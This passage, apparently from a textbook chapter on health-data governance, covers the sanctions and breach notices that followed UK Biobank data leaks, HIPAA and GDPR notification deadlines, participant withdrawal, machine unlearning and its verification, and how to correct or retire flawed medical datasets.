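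Sanctions range from a warning to a permanent ban. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* threatens bans and legal action, and it required researchers to review their old code by 30 April 2026. After the listings, UK Biobank banned whole hospitals. Such bans give institutions a strong reason to supervise their staff, but they also punish colleagues who did nothing wrong and might discourage a hospital from reporting its own leak.

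The law may require the holder to tell a regulator and the patients. The UK's version of the GDPR sets the same deadlines as the EU's.

| | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the regulator | Within 60 days of discovery if the breach affects 500 people or more; otherwise within 60 days of the end of the calendar year | Within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible |
| Telling patients | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
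| Telling the press | If the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state | Not required, but a public notice can replace individual messages that would take disproportionate effort |
| When no notice is due | The holder shows a low probability that anyone compromised the information | The breach is unlikely to put people at risk |

These duties cover only protected health information in the US and personal data in Europe. If a user leaks a file that meets Safe Harbor, the hospital owes no notice under HIPAA. But a file with a patient's name left in its notes does not meet Safe Harbor, so the hospital may owe notice if somebody finds such a name after the leak. European holders can rely less on having labelled the data anonymous, because a leak changes who can reach the data and so may make them personal. The European Commission has proposed extending the notification deadline from 72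 hours to 96 and requiring notice only for high-risk breaches.

UK Biobank met the 72-hour deadline, but its first emails to participants went out on 28 April, two weeks after the tip-off. It had agreed with the government to say nothing before the minister spoke, and then had to spread 313,000 emails over four days so that mail providers would not treat them as spam. It sent the last letters on 7 May. Many participants therefore heard the news from the media, and the investigation found that this timing upset people more than anything else. A data holder with half a million participants needs a tested way of writing to all of them before a leak happens.

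### When a participant withdraws

UK Biobank offers three levels of withdrawal. Participants can ask it to stop contacting them, ask it to also stop collecting new health records about them, or choose "no further use", which removes their data from future research and destroys their samples. Most of those who withdrew after the listings chose "no further use".

In a secure research environment, the data holder can delete a withdrawn participant's record once for all users. If users have downloaded the data, the holder has to send each of them a list of codes and trust them to delete the matching records. Published averages and graphs stay as they are, since one person's contribution is usually tiny and nobody can recall a printed paper. If the holder has destroyed the key that links codes to names, it may be unable to find the person's record, so the consent form should explain this.

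If the holder publishes a new version without the person, anyone with both versions can compare them and see which record was removed. The holder can reduce this risk by removing several people at once and issuing new codes, but someone could still match the remaining rows across versions by their contents.

### Removing a patient from a trained model

Removing a patient's data from a very simple model is easy. Suppose a hospital predicts length of stay from the average of 1,000 patients, who stayed 6,000 days in total. If a patient who stayed 40 days withdraws, the hospital subtracts those days and divides the remaining 5,960 by 999 patients to get 5.97 days, the same average it would have calculated without that patient's data.

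A neural network doesn't store a total from which one patient's contribution could be subtracted. Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous step, so a patient's scan in the first round slightly changes every later step. Methods that try to remove a record's influence anyway are called machine unlearning.

The exact way to remove a patient's record from a model is to retrain the model without it. In 2021, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a version that takes less computation. The developer splits the patients into, say, ten groups, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions. When one patient leaves, only one model needs retraining. But the 158 people who left UK Biobank would almost certainly fall across all ten groups, so removing them together would mean retraining every model, with no reduction in computation. Each model also learns from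 only a tenth of the patients, which is a serious drawback for rare diseases.

Approximate methods adjust the finished model. One briefly trains the model to increase its error on the withdrawn patient's record, then trains it a little more on the other patients' records to restore its performance. This takes much less computation than retraining, but it is hard to know when to stop increasing the error. If the error on that record becomes unusually high, it can itself reveal that the record was in the training data.

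Developers can test unlearning by running a membership inference attack on the adjusted model and comparing it with a model trained without the record. If the attack fails, a different one might succeed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models treated with some unlearning methods still kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, and that compressing the weights to four bits, a routine way of saving memory, raised this to 83%. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training with or without a given record can lead to practically the same weights. Inspecting the weights therefore can't prove that a record was removed, and an auditor has to verify what the developer did.

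Retraining from scratch is therefore the only sure way to remove a record from a neural network, and it works only if the starting weights come from a model that never saw the record and the developer also replaces any synthetic records or smaller models made from the old model. The hospital should then repeat its privacy audit, because Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that when they removed the most exposed records and retrained, other records that had seemed safe became exposed. If the old and new models are both public, an attacker may also be able to compare their answers to work out whose records were removed.

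None of this changes weights that people have already downloaded. UK Biobank's investigators thought there was a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce that data, so a model that has left the platform could also expose it. A hospital that wants to honour withdrawals fully should keep the weights private and let others query the model. One that publishes the weights should tell participants that withdrawing will affect only future versions. The hospital could collect withdrawals and retrain on a fixed schedule, such as once a year. The delay is easier to justify if the hospital trained the model with a strict differential privacy guarantee for each patient, because one person's record then has little effect on the weights.

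### Correcting and retiring datasets

Datasets also need changes when nobody has leaked anything. Labels turn out to be wrong, scans appear twice, or a reader finds a surname left in the data. The holder should publish a new numbered version with a list of changes and write to everyone who has the old one, which is possible only if the holder recorded who received it.

When a release contains an ordinary error, keeping the old version available lets others check papers that used it. If the error is a missed identifier, such as a patient's name, the holder should withdraw the old version, and the list of changes should not identify the note that contained the name. A user who kept both versions could still find the name by comparing them, though releasing the fix along with many other edits makes this harder.

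Some datasets are too flawed to repair, but others are unsuitable only for certain uses. During the pandemic, several developers trained COVID-19 models on X-rays of adults with the disease and a public set of X-rays of small children without it. Such a model can score well by telling children from adults. The children's set was fine for its original purpose, so the remedy was a clear warning about who was in it.

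A bad dataset can stay in use after it is taken down. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied withdrawn collections of photographs of people and found that researchers kept using copies and altered versions. The holder should therefore keep the dataset's page online without the files, state why it withdrew them and point to a replacement. Hospitals that publish models should name the exact version of the dataset they trained on, so that a user who reads the withdrawal notice can tell whether a model is affected.
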